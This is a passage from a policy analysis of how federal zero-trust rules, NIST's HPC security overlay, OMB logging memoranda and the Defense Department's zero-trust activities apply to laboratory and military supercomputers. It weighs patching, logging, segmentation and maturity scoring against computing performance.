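The draft overlay has no separate rule for EDR. The closest control is SI-3, on malicious code, which a site may tailor for any zone where it would harm performance. Guo and colleagues call real-time scanning of running programs the most effective method, but it is also the most likely to interrupt a synchronized job, so a site may have good reason to drop it from the computing zone.

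In their view, periodic scans of large file systems are often infeasible, so they rely partly on malware protection on the computers from which people log in. Organizational policy requires this protection, which scans data before they reach the supercomputer. This works for a laboratory's own laptops but is much weaker for a university researcher's own laptop, and it misses malicious code that a user writes on the supercomputer itself.

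Scanning for known vulnerabilities is easier because compute nodes are so alike. Under RA-5, a site may scan one node to represent all the identical ones. Many nodes have no disk and load their operating system from a shared image when they start, so the site can scan one copy of that image instead. For the 9,400-node machine, a single scan could replace 9,400 and would find any flaw in the shared software just as well.

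However, the scan does not show what has changed on the nodes since they loaded the image. If an intruder gained root privileges on a node and changed the software in its memory, the scan would not detect it. Restarting the node from the image would normally remove the change, but it would also destroy evidence of the break-in. The scan also does not examine firmware, which could differ between nodes.

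Integrity checks have a similar limit. SI-7 normally calls for tools that detect unauthorized changes to software and data. The draft limits it to system software, firmware and system information, and states that regularly checking an entire parallel file system is infeasible. A center could therefore detect a change to the shared compiler but miss one to the oceanographer's own model. If a thief altered a few lines of her code, she might unknowingly publish wrong results.

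The inventory rules also conflict with speed. CM-8(3) calls for automatic detection of unauthorized equipment. Guo and colleagues warn that an office inventory tool scanning from outside the supercomputer could slow it down or produce wrong results. They suggest inspecting the hardware when it is idle, or through a separate channel that does not involve the running system.

A busy supercomputer may have few idle periods for inspection, so someone could connect an unauthorized device during a five-day job and remove it before the next check. A separate management channel would help, but it might list only equipment that already responds on that channel. This gap matters more on a supercomputer than in most offices because an unauthorized device might mount the parallel file system.

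### Programs that nobody has approved

The moderate baseline includes CM-7(5), which allows a computer to run only programs on an approved list. An office can maintain such a list because its staff use the same few hundred programs for months. The oceanographer may compile a new version of her model ten times in an afternoon. If an administrator had to approve each version, the oceanographer could hardly work, and the administrator would have little basis for a decision without reading the code.

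The draft therefore allows self-developed software in the access and computing zones where the machine's mission calls for it, and notes that a complete software list may be impractical there. Under CM-11, users may install programs for themselves and their collaborators, but should not put those programs in the default location from which everyone's software loads unless the organization's policies permit it. The draft bars unprivileged user software from the management and storage zones. An approved list could still work well there, since only administrators log in and the software changes less often.

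Without a list of approved programs, the center can't tell from a program's name or origin whether it belongs on the machine. Such a list would block a cryptocurrency miner like those in the 2020 European intrusions on an office server, but on a supercomputer the miner would look like any other newly compiled program in a job submitted under a real researcher's name.

As compensating controls, Guo and colleagues suggest that users run their own software without special privileges and that sites consider separating programs and projects from one another. These measures limit the damage a bad program can do, but they don't identify it. The draft also advises users to follow secure coding practices, which helps prevent mistakes but not deliberate theft. To find a mining program, a center would have to monitor how jobs behave, such as whether a job listed as a climate model reads climate data,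 and this would again add monitoring overhead to the nodes.

Unfamiliar programs also make EDR harder to use. A tool designed for offices may mistake an ordinary parallel job for an attack, because the job can be a new, unsigned program that opens thousands of network connections. Stopping the program on one node could bring down the job on all the others. A cautious site might use EDR on compute nodes only to raise alarms, and have a person decide how to respond.

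### Patching during a five-day job

Long jobs also interfere with patching. Suppose a vendor releases a patch for a serious flaw on Tuesday, and the laboratory's policy allows three days to install it. The oceanographer's job is due to run on 2,000 nodes until Saturday afternoon. On Friday, the center must either stop the job, which loses her progress since its last saved state, or leave the flaw in place for another day.

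The draft mentions this conflict under SI-2, the control on fixing flaws, but says only that such jobs need "special handling". Elsewhere it says that administrators can use the scheduler for rolling upgrades, which patch each node when its current job ends. If the scheduler also kept new jobs off unpatched nodes, only programs already running could exploit the flaw. The center could patch its login nodes sooner, since the five-day job does not run on them.

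A rolling upgrade would still leave the oceanographer's nodes exposed until Saturday, and an intruder who already had a job running would keep the opportunity until that job ended. Even idle nodes may have to wait because, as Guo and colleagues point out, vendors release updates on their own schedules, and patches for software from other suppliers take time to integrate.

### Which events to log

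When a center can't stop every bad program, good logs can help it work out afterward what happened. But on a supercomputer, the logs themselves can become a burden. If the ocean model ran 64 processes on each of 2,000 nodes and every process opened 100 files at the start, that one job would add 12.8 million entries to a log of file openings, most of them nearly identical.

Under AU-2 and AU-3, the draft gives the management zone the highest priority for detailed logging, followed by the access zone, with data storage and computing last. Sites may remove duplicate records and log fewer kinds of events if the added risk is tolerable. Guo and colleagues advise more caution about cutting records of privileged actions, such as those taken by administrators, because losing them may be more dangerous.

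This order makes sense because a takeover of the management zone would affect the whole machine. But suppose a thief used the oceanographer's stolen login to copy her colleagues' files. The access zone's logs would show a login from an unfamiliar address, and the scheduler's would show the job and its nodes. Without detailed records from the computing or storage zones, the center might never learn which files the thief read or whom to warn.

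Diskless nodes are another weakness because they send their logs to a central service and have no permanent place to store them if that service fails. The draft therefore urges sites to respond quickly when logging fails. An intruder who could overload the service might also erase much of the record of the intrusion.

### The 2026 logging memorandum

The draft overlay refers readers to M-21-31, an OMB memorandum from August 2021, for advice on logging. OMB rescinded M-21-31 and replaced it with M-26-14 on May 22, 2026, eighteen days after the final overlay came out.

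OMB had introduced the old rules after the SolarWinds intrusion, in which attackers reached federal agencies through a software supplier. The rules required agencies to keep logs for 30 months, according to Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. They also required agencies to keep full recordings of network traffic for 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) reported doubts about whether the recordings were worth the cost, since an agency would probably not discover a break-in within three days. The cost could be extreme for a supercomputer, because one 100 Gb/s connection running at full speed carries about 3.2 petabytes in 72 hours.

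GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed an August 2023 deadline for advanced logging, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and limits on sharing threat information.

Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, conceded that keeping vast amounts of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. M-26-14 asks for logs that serve two purposes: spotting suspicious activity as it happens, and investigating a break-in afterward. It does not mention recording full network traffic. CISA published the accompanying technical guide in August 2026, and agencies' logging plans were due on November 18, according to Edwards (2026), in *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*. Counting from the same starting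 date gives these deadlines for the memorandum's maturity levels:

| Level | Deadline | Share of a system's assets with the required logs | How long to keep logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 18, 2026 | 50% | Retrievable for 6 months |
| 2 | February 16, 2027 | 80% | Retrievable for 12 months |
| 3 | July 6, 2027 | 90% | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 |
| 4 | None | 95% | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 |

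"Searchable" logs are available immediately, while "retrievable" ones may first have to be restored from slower storage. The memorandum is inconsistent about searchable logs. An appendix lists six months of them as a minimum for everyone, but the maturity model requires that only at Level 4, which has no deadline.

M-26-14 covers systems that other parties operate for an agency, so it applies to the laboratories' unclassified supercomputers. It excludes national security systems, which include the weapons laboratories' classified machines. A contractor's own duty to comply still depends on the Energy Department passing the new rules down to it.

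The shorter retention period helps laboratories somewhat. They may also be able to store logs on site if the department's central security team can readily use them, which would avoid copying huge volumes of data to a central store. But the memorandum makes no exception for supercomputers, and its way of counting assets suits them poorly. For example, a supercomputer might have 9,400 compute nodes and 300 other servers. If the laboratory logged all 300 servers thoroughly but collected nothing from the compute nodes, it would cover about 3% of the hardware and fail Level 1. Good scores elsewhere would not help, because a system's overall rating is that of its weakest element.

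An agency could get around this because the percentages count only the logs that its own plan requires, and the plan could require very little from each compute node. A short record of each node's jobs and administrator logins might be enough for the node to count as covered. That would fit the overlay's priorities, but it would be hard to reconcile with another of Vought's minimum requirements, identifying the data that someone has accessed, changed or destroyed.

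According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA favors collection methods suited to each source and does not insist on one central store. But it warns that summarized logs can be useless in an investigation if the summaries leave out important details. A supercomputer center that merges millions of similar records would therefore have to make sure it didn't discard any that differed.

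Much of the public praise for M-26-14 has come from people who work for technology vendors. Hemant Baidwan, a former acting security chief at the Department of Homeland Security who now works for Knox Systems, called it "a practical reset" in GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security*. An executive at Elastic praised the memo's flexibility in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026).

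Nick Leiserson, a former White House cybersecurity official now at the Institute for Security and Technology, objected to the timing. OMB withdrew the old rules at once but left agencies to wait for CISA's guide. He told CyberScoop that this gave them a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more, and that "moving from that to nothing is not ideal". CISA published its guide in August, but agencies still had 210 days between the end of the old rules and the first new maturity deadline. Such a gap could have longer effects for supercomputers, because a laboratory plans much of its log storage when it buys the machine. The draft overlay advises sites to consider future logging needs when they buy, but a laboratory that wrote its specifications in the summer of 2026 would have had to guess those needs.

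## The Defense Department's separate track

The Defense Department has until September 30, 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, to complete a fixed list of 91 zero-trust activities on its information systems, including supercomputers. A system that can't comply needs a waiver from the department's chief information officer. The Energy Department leaves much more to each site. But the defense activities for users, devices, data and networks don't mention supercomputers, and those that would most change how compute nodes trust one another belong to a later level, due in 2032.

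### From architecture to checklist

The Defense Department began work on zero trust before the White House did. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the department's networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA) submitted a draft reference architecture for review in September 2020. The department published version 1.0 on May 13, 2021, the day after President Biden's executive order. The Department of Defense's *Zero Trust Reference Architecture* (2022), the current version 2.0, describes what a zero-trust system should be able to do rather than how to build one. DISA and NSA also asked for "minimizing temporal delays in authentication mechanisms", which supercomputer operators could cite when an authentication check would slow a job.

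The department sorts its zero-trust capabilities into seven pillars: users, devices, applications and workloads, data, network and environment, automation and orchestration, and visibility and analytics. The first five closely match the pillars that OMB took from CISA's maturity model.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Zero Trust Strategy* (2022) set a target level, the minimum needed to manage currently known threats, and an advanced level, the complete set of capabilities. According to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*, an accompanying roadmap breaks 45 capabilities into 152 activities, 91 of them at the target level. SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent* gives the number of activities and the date for the advanced level.

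| Level | Activities | Deadline | Examples that matter for a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 91 | End of fiscal 2027 | List all users; check devices before they connect; divide the network into zones |
| Advanced | 61 | Fiscal 2032 | Separate the individual processes on one computer; make devices prove their identity to each other with certificates |

The list gives the outcomes that the Department of Defense expects from each activity. People asked what the activities in the first version, from January 2023, were for, so the department added an "end state" to the target-level activities in a later revision. The department also specified whether its central offices or its components, which include the military services, the defense agencies and the combatant commands, have to act.

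The defense list is less strict about logins than OMB's memorandum. OMB told civilian agencies to stop accepting one-time codes. The defense list allows approved hardware tokens "as needed" and gives RSA SecurID, which Oak Ridge and Livermore use, as an example. A login method that conflicts with the civilian rule could therefore satisfy the defense one.

The defense list is stricter about devices. At the target level, components must block every unmanaged device, whether it connects remotely or from inside the building. A personal laptop can qualify only if the component manages it and limits its access. A university researcher who uses her own laptop to reach Frontier might need a different one for a defense supercomputer.

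### Upgrade the machine or move to a cloud

The strategy's baseline route to the target level is to upgrade existing systems. The department also considered two others, commercial cloud services and a government-owned cloud. The roadmap's suggested schedule still follows the baseline route, although its planners no longer focus on that route alone.

Upgrading is the only route that applies directly to a supercomputer that is already installed. A center can improve logins, administrator accounts and logging fairly easily, but it may have to wait for its next purchase to change the compute network or the file system.

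A commercial cloud could also run batch jobs, since cloud companies rent out clusters with fast internal networks. The provider would supply many of the checks on users, storage and other customers. But checking each message between a job's nodes would take about as much time there as in a government building. The department would also depend on the security of the cloud platform. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) describes a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform. Experts told Bernstein that the breach showed zero trust to be a moving target rather than an end state.

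A government-owned cloud suits a new supercomputer best because the builders could plan the identity service, the project boundaries and the network together, as the Isambard team did in Britain. The department would keep control of the hardware but would have to pay for a new machine or a major rebuild.

### The 2025 memorandum and later guidance

The department normally makes a strategy's goals binding through formal issuances. On July 17, 2025, it issued Directive-type Memorandum 25-003, "Implementing the DoD Zero Trust Strategy". The department uses such memoranda for policy that can't wait for a permanent instruction, and they expire unless extended.

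Directive-Type Memorandum 25-003 was due to expire on July 17, 2026, according to *Directive-Type Memorandums*, an official list from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), as of May 2026. It is unclear whether the department then extended or replaced it. Extensions are common. For example, a memorandum from 2013 was still on the list after six changes. In late November, after the expiry date, Harper (2026) reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* that the department and the military services still faced the 2027 deadline, which the department had set in 2022.

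The strategy that the memorandum implements covers the department's networks, national security systems, industrial controls and computers built into other equipment. It applies even to a disconnected supercomputer, because its definition of the department's information network includes stand-alone systems. However, the director of NSA sets the zero-trust guidance for national security systems, so a classified defense supercomputer may have to meet different requirements from an unclassified one of the same design.

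The department has also published zero-trust overlays, which connect its zero-trust activities to the standard federal security controls. Les Call, director of its zero-trust office, said in GovCIO Media's *New Zero Trust Overlays Codify DOD Cybersecurity Strategy* that system owners were probably already applying many of these controls. He compared zero trust to a house with locks on the inside doors as well as the outside ones. The computing zone of a supercomputer lacks such internal barriers.

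The defense overlays show which controls a system needs to reach zero trust, while NIST's HPC overlay shows how to adapt controls so that a supercomputer can still do its work. A defense center may want to use both, but they can conflict. For example, NIST's draft accepted that many supercomputer centers never make users reauthenticate, while the defense list requires authentication several times per session at the target level, depending on how critical the system and data are.

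On January 30, 2026, the NSA released the first two phases of its implementation guidelines, which describe the steps from taking stock of an organization's systems to reaching the target level (NSA, 2026). According to SC Media, the department had also planned a second version of the strategy for around March 2026, to cover weapons, industrial equipment and other systems beyond ordinary IT. It is unclear whether the department has released it, and Harper's November report does not mention it.

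Some of the shared services are late. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on November 9 that DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype identity system for the whole department. DISA called such a system the "critical first layer" of its zero-trust architecture but was still seeking a prototype less than 11 months before the deadline.

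### Exceptions from the top

A component or system owner that can't meet the mandate for a system must send a waiver request to the department's zero-trust office every year. The chief information officer decides whether to grant it, using standards set in advance. At an Energy Department laboratory, the authorizing official for the machine can waive a control. Under the defense strategy, an authorizing official can receive proof that a system has reached the target level but can't excuse a system from reaching it.

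Suppose a supercomputer enters service in 2025, can't meet one target-level activity, and retires at the end of fiscal 2031. Its owner would need a separate waiver for each fiscal year from 2028 through 2031. The four requests make the gap harder to forget, but they also take staff time, and by the third year they may become a formality if the hardware can't change.

The strategy doesn't require an immediate or complete upgrade of legacy systems that don't justify one, provided their owners use other suitable controls until they can modernize or retire them. It doesn't define how old a legacy system has to be. A three-year-old supercomputer is hardly obsolete, but it may be as difficult to change as a much older office system.

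Several activities also allow their own exceptions. For example, a component may keep an application that can't work with an access gateway if the component accepts the risk through a "risk-based methodical approach". The list does not specify who approves these smaller exceptions. A center might be able to use one for its parallel file system and report the activity as complete, without seeking a waiver for the whole machine.

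### What is known about HPCMP

HPCMP provides supercomputers at Army, Navy and Air Force sites, including the Army Research Laboratory in Maryland, the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio and, in Mississippi, the Army's engineering research center in Vicksburg and the Navy's center at Stennis Space Center. The Defense Research and Engineering Network links the supercomputers to the department's laboratories and test sites. The users are mainly the department's scientists and engineers, along with contractors and university researchers who work on its projects.

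These users fit the defense rules better than Oak Ridge's users would. Many carry the department's smart card and work on computers it manages. HPCMP users normally log in by obtaining a Kerberos ticket with that card or a hardware token. The card resists phishing, so HPCMP probably has less to change at login than the Energy Department centers that rely on one-time codes.

HPCMP does not appear to have published a zero-trust plan, but under the strategy, at least one component's plan should cover its machines. Components had to submit plans by September 23, 2023, for applying zero trust across all their infrastructure and systems. The strategy gives the department's main unclassified and secret networks as examples and does not name the research network, but its broad definitions almost certainly include it. Because the centers are in three military services, more than one service's plan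 may apply to HPCMP.

HPCMP staff helped write both of NIST's HPC security documents, so the program's centers may well follow them, but this is an inference. Any estimate of how many of the 91 activities the centers have finished, or whether they have asked for waivers, is also an inference.

Audits may not fill the gap. The DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) examined whether the department had followed the law that required the zero-trust plans. The inspector general addressed it to the chief information officer, the National Guard Bureau and three support agencies, but not to the services that host HPCMP's centers.

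The centers will also need people who can run the new controls. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, the director of DISA, told a conference in November 2026 that configuring a zero-trust environment was "non-trivial". Harper reports that Stanton called it "a dream" to give a command a complex system without training its staff and expect good results. Supercomputer staff would have to learn these tools and work out how to use them without slowing jobs.

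### Four activities on a batch supercomputer

With no public plan to examine, the best available test is to apply the list's wording to a typical machine. Suppose the oceanographer works for the Navy and runs her five-day model on 2,000 nodes of an HPCMP supercomputer. All four of these activities are due by the 2027 deadline:

| Activity | What the department expects |
|---|---|
| 1.1.1, user inventory | The component identifies its ordinary and privileged users, the applications that keep their own accounts, and the authoritative source of identities |
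| 2.2.1, device compliance | Every device passes all mandated checks before it connects, in all environments |
| 5.4.2, micro-segmentation | The component creates network zones and limits access for each individual user and device |
| 5.4.4, data in transit | The component protects data that cross system boundaries or move between parts of the architecture |

**User inventory.** A center could complete most of this activity without changing the compute nodes. It already needs accounts to control access and charge computing time to projects, and the list allows manual record-keeping at first. Applications with their own accounts are harder to find, because researchers can start a database or web-based notebook inside a job and protect it with a password the center has never seen.

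The inventory also has to be updated when people leave. If the oceanographer left the Navy on Friday with three jobs in the queue, closing her account would stop her from logging in, but the scheduler might still start the jobs on Sunday unless it checked her account again or someone canceled them. The activity links the inventory to the process for departing staff, but it doesn't mention queued jobs.

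The department's Comply to Connect approach checks a device's compliance before letting it onto the network. This works well for a managed laptop, which can report its patches and antivirus status before it reaches the login node. A diskless compute node loads its operating system over the network, so it has nothing to report until it has connected. The computing center could first attach each node to a restricted network, load and check the software there, and then let the scheduler use the node.

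This check would take very little computing time. If it took 30 seconds on each of the 2,000 nodes, it would use about 17 node-hours per restart, compared with 240,000 node-hours for the five-day job. Unlike a monitoring agent, it would finish before the job began, so it would not delay any messages. But a node that passed on Monday could be compromised on Tuesday and stay connected until Saturday.

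To catch such a change, the center would need monitoring during the job, which the list also requires. Another target-level activity calls for EDR software that covers the "maximum amount" of services and applications and feeds its findings into Comply to Connect. A center could argue that this maximum is low on compute nodes, since an interruption on one node can slow a whole job.

**Micro-segmentation.** NIST's four zones would provide the network zones that this activity calls for, but they would not limit each user's access. InfiniBand and Slingshot networks can divide nodes into partitions that can't exchange messages with one another. If the scheduler created a partition for each job and removed it afterward, the oceanographer's 2,000 nodes could communicate with each other but not with other users' nodes. This would also suit a related activity, 5.4.1, which calls for automated changes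 to network policy.

The file system would remain a problem, because every partition has to reach it. Neither partitions nor a user-based firewall like Lincoln Laboratory's would stop an intruder with root on one node from posing as another user to the storage servers. A center could therefore create convincing zones and still fall short of limiting access "on a Per-Identity basis" to the file system, where it matters most.

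The target level does not require separation between the processes of a single job. The department put both process-level segmentation and certificate checks between devices in the advanced level, so the ocean model can keep its fast, unchecked messages through 2027 without violating this part of the list.

**Data in transit.** Encrypting the oceanographer's SSH connection and file transfers would cover data that enter or leave the supercomputer. It is unclear whether messages between compute nodes also need protection, because the expected outcome calls for protection "across architecture components" and the department does not define "architecture component". These messages are exempt if the whole supercomputer is one component, but not if each node is a separate component.

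The list also describes the data requirement in two ways. The outcomes require "protection", which a private network might provide, but the end state describes data as "securely encrypted and monitored", which rules out a private network without encryption. Unlike the Energy Department's encryption rule, this activity has no "if technically feasible" qualifier. A cautious center would seek a waiver or a written interpretation before relying on its private network.

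Some activities outside this test would be even harder. The list calls for an inventory of approved applications and code, including software developed in-house, with the version and patch level of each. A center could do this for its compilers and shared libraries, but not easily for researchers' own programs. Components must also develop most new applications through approved, automated pipelines that test the code for security. The department presumably had its business and military software in mind, but the wording does not exempt research programs.

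### Fixed activities or local judgment

The defense approach makes delay easier to see because it has a deadline, a common list of outcomes and an office that collects progress reports from every component. Under the Energy Department's order, a laboratory can stay compliant with a current plan even if that plan shows slow progress. A defense component can choose its own technology but must prove that it has achieved the listed outcomes.

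A count of completed activities can still mislead. A military service could finish 86 of the 91 activities, about 95 percent, and have only those for compute nodes and file systems left. Readers would then learn almost nothing about its supercomputers from that figure. The department also measures many outcomes across a whole component, such as the Army or Navy, where a few supercomputers make up a tiny share of the devices.

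The Energy Department delegates these decisions, so an authorizing official who knows why a scan would stall a job can accept a substitute in the same meeting. The defense chief information officer is less likely to know those details, but is better placed to notice that three centers have asked for the same waiver and to demand a common solution. Neither department routinely publishes its exceptions, so outsiders can't tell which system leaves fewer gaps.

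Stanton has described a compromise between central rules and local judgment on the department's secret network. A corps commander could accept risks inside the commander's own area, but data leaving it would pass through security equipment before reaching the wider network. HPC centers already work similarly, with free movement inside a job and stronger checks at the system's edge. This protects other organizations from the supercomputer, but it doesn't protect the supercomputer's users from one another.

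The department already has a separate set of zero-trust activities for operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power and water supply. Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in the zero-trust office, told DefenseScoop that the required outcomes would vary because these systems differ intrinsically from IT. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025) also gives them different notional dates from IT, fiscal 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level.

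Supercomputers have no such list and remain under the IT deadline, although their compute nodes differ from office computers in ways that affect many of the activities. HPCMP and the zero-trust office could use the HPC overlay as a starting point for a short supplement specifying whether a compute node counts as an architecture component and which checks a node must pass before the scheduler may use it. Each center would then not have to argue the same points in a yearly waiver request.

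## How laboratory supercomputers score against the federal maturity model

Civilian agencies have CISA's maturity model, which describes four stages in each of five pillars, rather than a fixed checklist like the Defense Department's 91 activities. A supercomputer that followed NIST's HPC overlay would probably reach the second stage for identity and networks and stay at the first for devices, applications and data. People disagree about whether that reflects weak security or a model that fits supercomputers badly. The Energy Department's inspector general has found many weaknesses at the department's sites, but its public reports don't cover supercomputers.

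### The four stages

CISA released version 2.0 of its *Zero Trust Maturity Model* on April 11, 2023, to replace a 2021 version (CISA, 2023). There seems to be no version 3, and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer*, from January 2026, still lists version 2.0. By August 2025, the model's web page carried an "Archived Content" notice that such pages may be out of date, but CISA does not appear to have withdrawn the model.

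An agency starts at the Traditional stage, where staff configure accounts and security rules by hand and limit a user's privileges only when first granting access. At the Initial stage, it begins to automate this work. At Advanced, automated controls work together across the pillars, and a user's privileges change with the risk. At Optimal, users and machines get only the access they need, when they need it.

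Each pillar has several functions with their own criteria. The table paraphrases one function per pillar from CISA's *Zero Trust Maturity Model* (2023).

| Pillar and function | Traditional | Initial | Advanced | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: authentication | Passwords or multi-factor login, with fixed access | Multi-factor login plus other facts, such as location | First use of phishing-resistant login for everyone | Phishing-resistant checks throughout the session |
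| Devices: access to resources | No information needed about the user's device | Reports from some devices before access | Verified information at first access | Real-time analysis of the device's risk |
| Networks: segmentation | One large perimeter with few limits inside | First isolation of critical workloads | Small perimeters around more computers and applications | Small perimeters everywhere, with connections only as needed |
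| Applications: development | Ad hoc development and testing | Formal process for releasing code | No developer access to the production system for releasing code | Changes only through automated redeployment |
| Data: encryption | Very little | All data in transit, and stored data where feasible | All data, to the maximum extent possible | Also data in use, where appropriate |

CISA describes the model as "a general guide", so a low score is not a violation. The model is also meant for an agency's whole computing environment, and scoring a single machine goes beyond that intended use. It does not cover risk acceptance, the Energy Department's main way of handling supercomputers that can't meet a rule. If an authorizing official accepts a private network in place of encryption, the laboratory may be compliant, but its encryption score does not improve.

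### Scoring a machine that follows the overlay

No official rating of a laboratory supercomputer appears to be public, so the scores below are an interpretation of CISA's criteria, and another reader could reasonably place some of them one stage higher or lower. When the functions in a pillar are at different stages, the score is based mostly on those that matter most if an intruder gets in. Suppose a laboratory runs a 9,400-node open-science supercomputer according to the May 2025 draft of the overlay. Researchers log in with a password and a one-time code, and the login node also checks where each attempt comes from. The compute nodes exchange unencrypted messages over a private network.

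The machine scores Initial for identity because of its location check. Without it, the machine would score Traditional, where CISA places multi-factor login with fixed access rights. The overlay does not require such a check, so a laboratory that met only the overlay's requirements could score lower. The scheduler controls access better than the login node, because Guo and colleagues tie a user's access to compute nodes to her running job. This is close to the "need-based and session-based" access that CISA expects at Advanced.

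Giving every user a security key would raise authentication to Advanced, CISA's third stage. OMB's login goal for 2024 was therefore already at that stage, although OMB described its goals as a starting point. The machine could not reach Optimal while the center never made users authenticate again after login, because CISA expects continuous validation at that stage.

The laboratory scores Traditional for devices because it gives researchers access without collecting any information about their laptops. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that HPC systems typically have "a far more permissive posture" toward outside computers than the rest of the organization does. To reach Initial, the laboratory would have to make at least some laptops report their condition and use that information to decide on access. The compute nodes would score higher on their own, since administrators can manage them through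 one shared image, but session theft often starts on the user's laptop.

The machine scores Initial for networks because it isolates its most critical part. Under the draft overlay, administrators reach the management zone through an approved gateway, on a separate path from ordinary users. The computing zone by itself would score Traditional because it has few limits on which nodes can reach one another.

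Moving up to Advanced would take smaller perimeters inside the machine, a technique called microsegmentation. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (July 2025) covers concepts and planning, and describes the technique as a way to reduce the attack surface, limit an intruder's movement and make small groups of resources easier to monitor. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Part One of Zero Trust Microsegmentation Guidance* (2025) reported that CISA planned a second, technical guide with detailed scenarios. That guide would be more useful to someone trying to divide an InfiniBand network by job.

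A lack of encryption could still hold the network score down. At the Advanced stage, CISA expects encryption for "all applicable" internal and external protocols. A laboratory could argue that the protocols carrying messages between compute nodes are not applicable, just as it could argue under the Energy Department's order that encrypting those messages is not feasible.

Applications score Traditional, mainly because of how software is developed. The oceanographer edits, compiles and runs her model on the same production machine, often without any security testing. The Advanced level requires that developers no longer have access to the production system to release code. On a supercomputer the developers are the users, so this criterion would shut out many of the people the machine is for. The machine does well on one function, since CISA wants agencies to make applications available to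 authorized users over public networks, and open-science centers have done this for years. If the laboratory counted only the software its own staff install, it could reach Initial or higher.

The machine also scores Traditional for data. CISA expects an agency at Initial to encrypt all data in transit, and to encrypt stored data "where feasible." The unencrypted messages between nodes don't meet the requirement for data in transit. They don't keep the machine out of Initial for networks, though, because there an agency only has to begin encrypting traffic to internal applications. Ordinary file permissions also count against the machine's data score because they are static, meaning they don't change with the user's device or behavior.

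As with the Defense Department's rule on data in transit, the score for data depends largely on whether each node counts as a separate computer. If the whole supercomputer counts as one computer, messages between its nodes are internal, and the score could rise without any change to the hardware.

### An enclave or an old perimeter

Many HPC operators prefer to treat the supercomputer as one computer. In March 2023, NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) held an HPC security workshop with 102 participants, more than half of whom held key roles in HPC security. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2023), in *3rd High-Performance Computing Security Workshop*, compiled the discussions from note-takers' records and did not vouch for their accuracy or completeness. The report is good evidence of what practitioners think, but most of them would have to follow any stricter rules and may therefore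 be biased against them.

One group at the workshop wanted to promote defining HPC as "a single, monolithic system" instead of a thousand different ones. A panel said an organization could regard its HPC system as a "distinct enclave", a group of resources with its own boundary. Some panelists' organizations already gave their supercomputers a separate authorization boundary, while others included them in the site-wide boundary. The participants listed zero trust as a topic for future systems, although OMB had issued its memorandum 14 months earlier.

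NIST's definition of zero trust partly supports the enclave view. In SP 800-207, Rose and colleagues describe an enclave-based design, in which one gateway protects a group of resources. They suggest it for older applications and data centers that can't put a gateway in front of each resource. But they warn that the gateway may be unable to protect each resource individually, and that users may be able to see resources they have no right to access.

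The opposing argument is that a strong login followed by implicit trust inside the system is still perimeter security. CISA criticizes legacy systems for relying on implicit trust and seldom reassessing access, and that criticism also fits a supercomputer well. CISA also quotes a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which said that a user should not gain access to sensitive information through "a single verification done at the enterprise perimeter".

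Some practitioners share the concern about the interior. Ryan Adamson of Oak Ridge's computing facility told the workshop that security is severely lacking in the design of HPC systems and is often an afterthought. He described a previously unknown vulnerability in a machine once on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. Sean Peisert of Berkeley Lab pointed out that physical isolation protects data from outsiders but not from other users or the computing center itself. Both spoke two years before the draft overlay came out, so they were criticizing HPC practice in general.

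Comparing a machine that follows the overlay to an old perimeter is only partly fair, because ordinary users who log in still cannot reach the management zone or administrators' accounts. The criticism is much stronger for the file system, where connections are still trusted because they come from the internal network.

Rose and colleagues offer the enclave design for places that can't protect each resource separately. A laboratory using the enclave defense would therefore need to explain why it can't check most connections at each node, as Lincoln Laboratory's user-based firewall does. An enclave is easiest to defend when everyone inside has the same rights, as in a single job. An enclave around the whole machine puts an intruder alongside researchers from unrelated projects, and even an enclave around each job would leave the shared file system exposed.

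Operators also argue that controls should be based on risk, and for some controls they have a good case. The workshop group on difficult controls thought that allowing only approved programs to run would not change the risk much, because most research programs spend their time computing, have simple inputs and outputs, and run without special privileges. It recommended scanning for malware on the edge and gateway nodes where files enter, and on the file systems that hold system and configuration data. That would avoid scanning petabytes of research data, but it would miss a program that an intruder with a stolen account compiled on the machine itself. Such a program could be a cryptocurrency miner, which also needs no special privileges.

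The participants also had no settled view of which controls work. One group listed antivirus scanning and endpoint detection among the measures that are often easy to apply and highly effective on HPC systems, but it also listed antivirus software and endpoint protection among the least effective and said that they slow the machine significantly. The group may have had login nodes in mind for the first list and compute nodes for the second, but the workshop report does not explain the difference. If experienced operators can't agree on this, an authorizing official will find it hard to judge whether a laboratory's choice of controls reflects the risk.

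Operators of five NSF-supported centers said their worst fear was an incident that called the science into question. An intruder who took over a compute node could cause one by quietly changing another project's data, without stopping a job or stealing anything. This is a reason to put more protection inside the machine. But the same operators said that researchers who can't use one supercomputer effectively may choose another. A center that adds inconvenient checks could lose users, and the benefit of those checks is hard to see until something goes wrong.

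Lowell Wofford of Amazon Web Services, who co-wrote SP 800-223, proposed a compromise at the workshop. Software would create a separate "walled garden" on demand for each customer or application, and a common layer would enforce access policies across the computing infrastructure. This keeps the fast, trusted interior but makes it smaller and temporary. It would address most of the criticism of the perimeter if the storage servers also enforced those policies, though the workshop report gives no measurements of such a system's performance.

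### What the inspector general found

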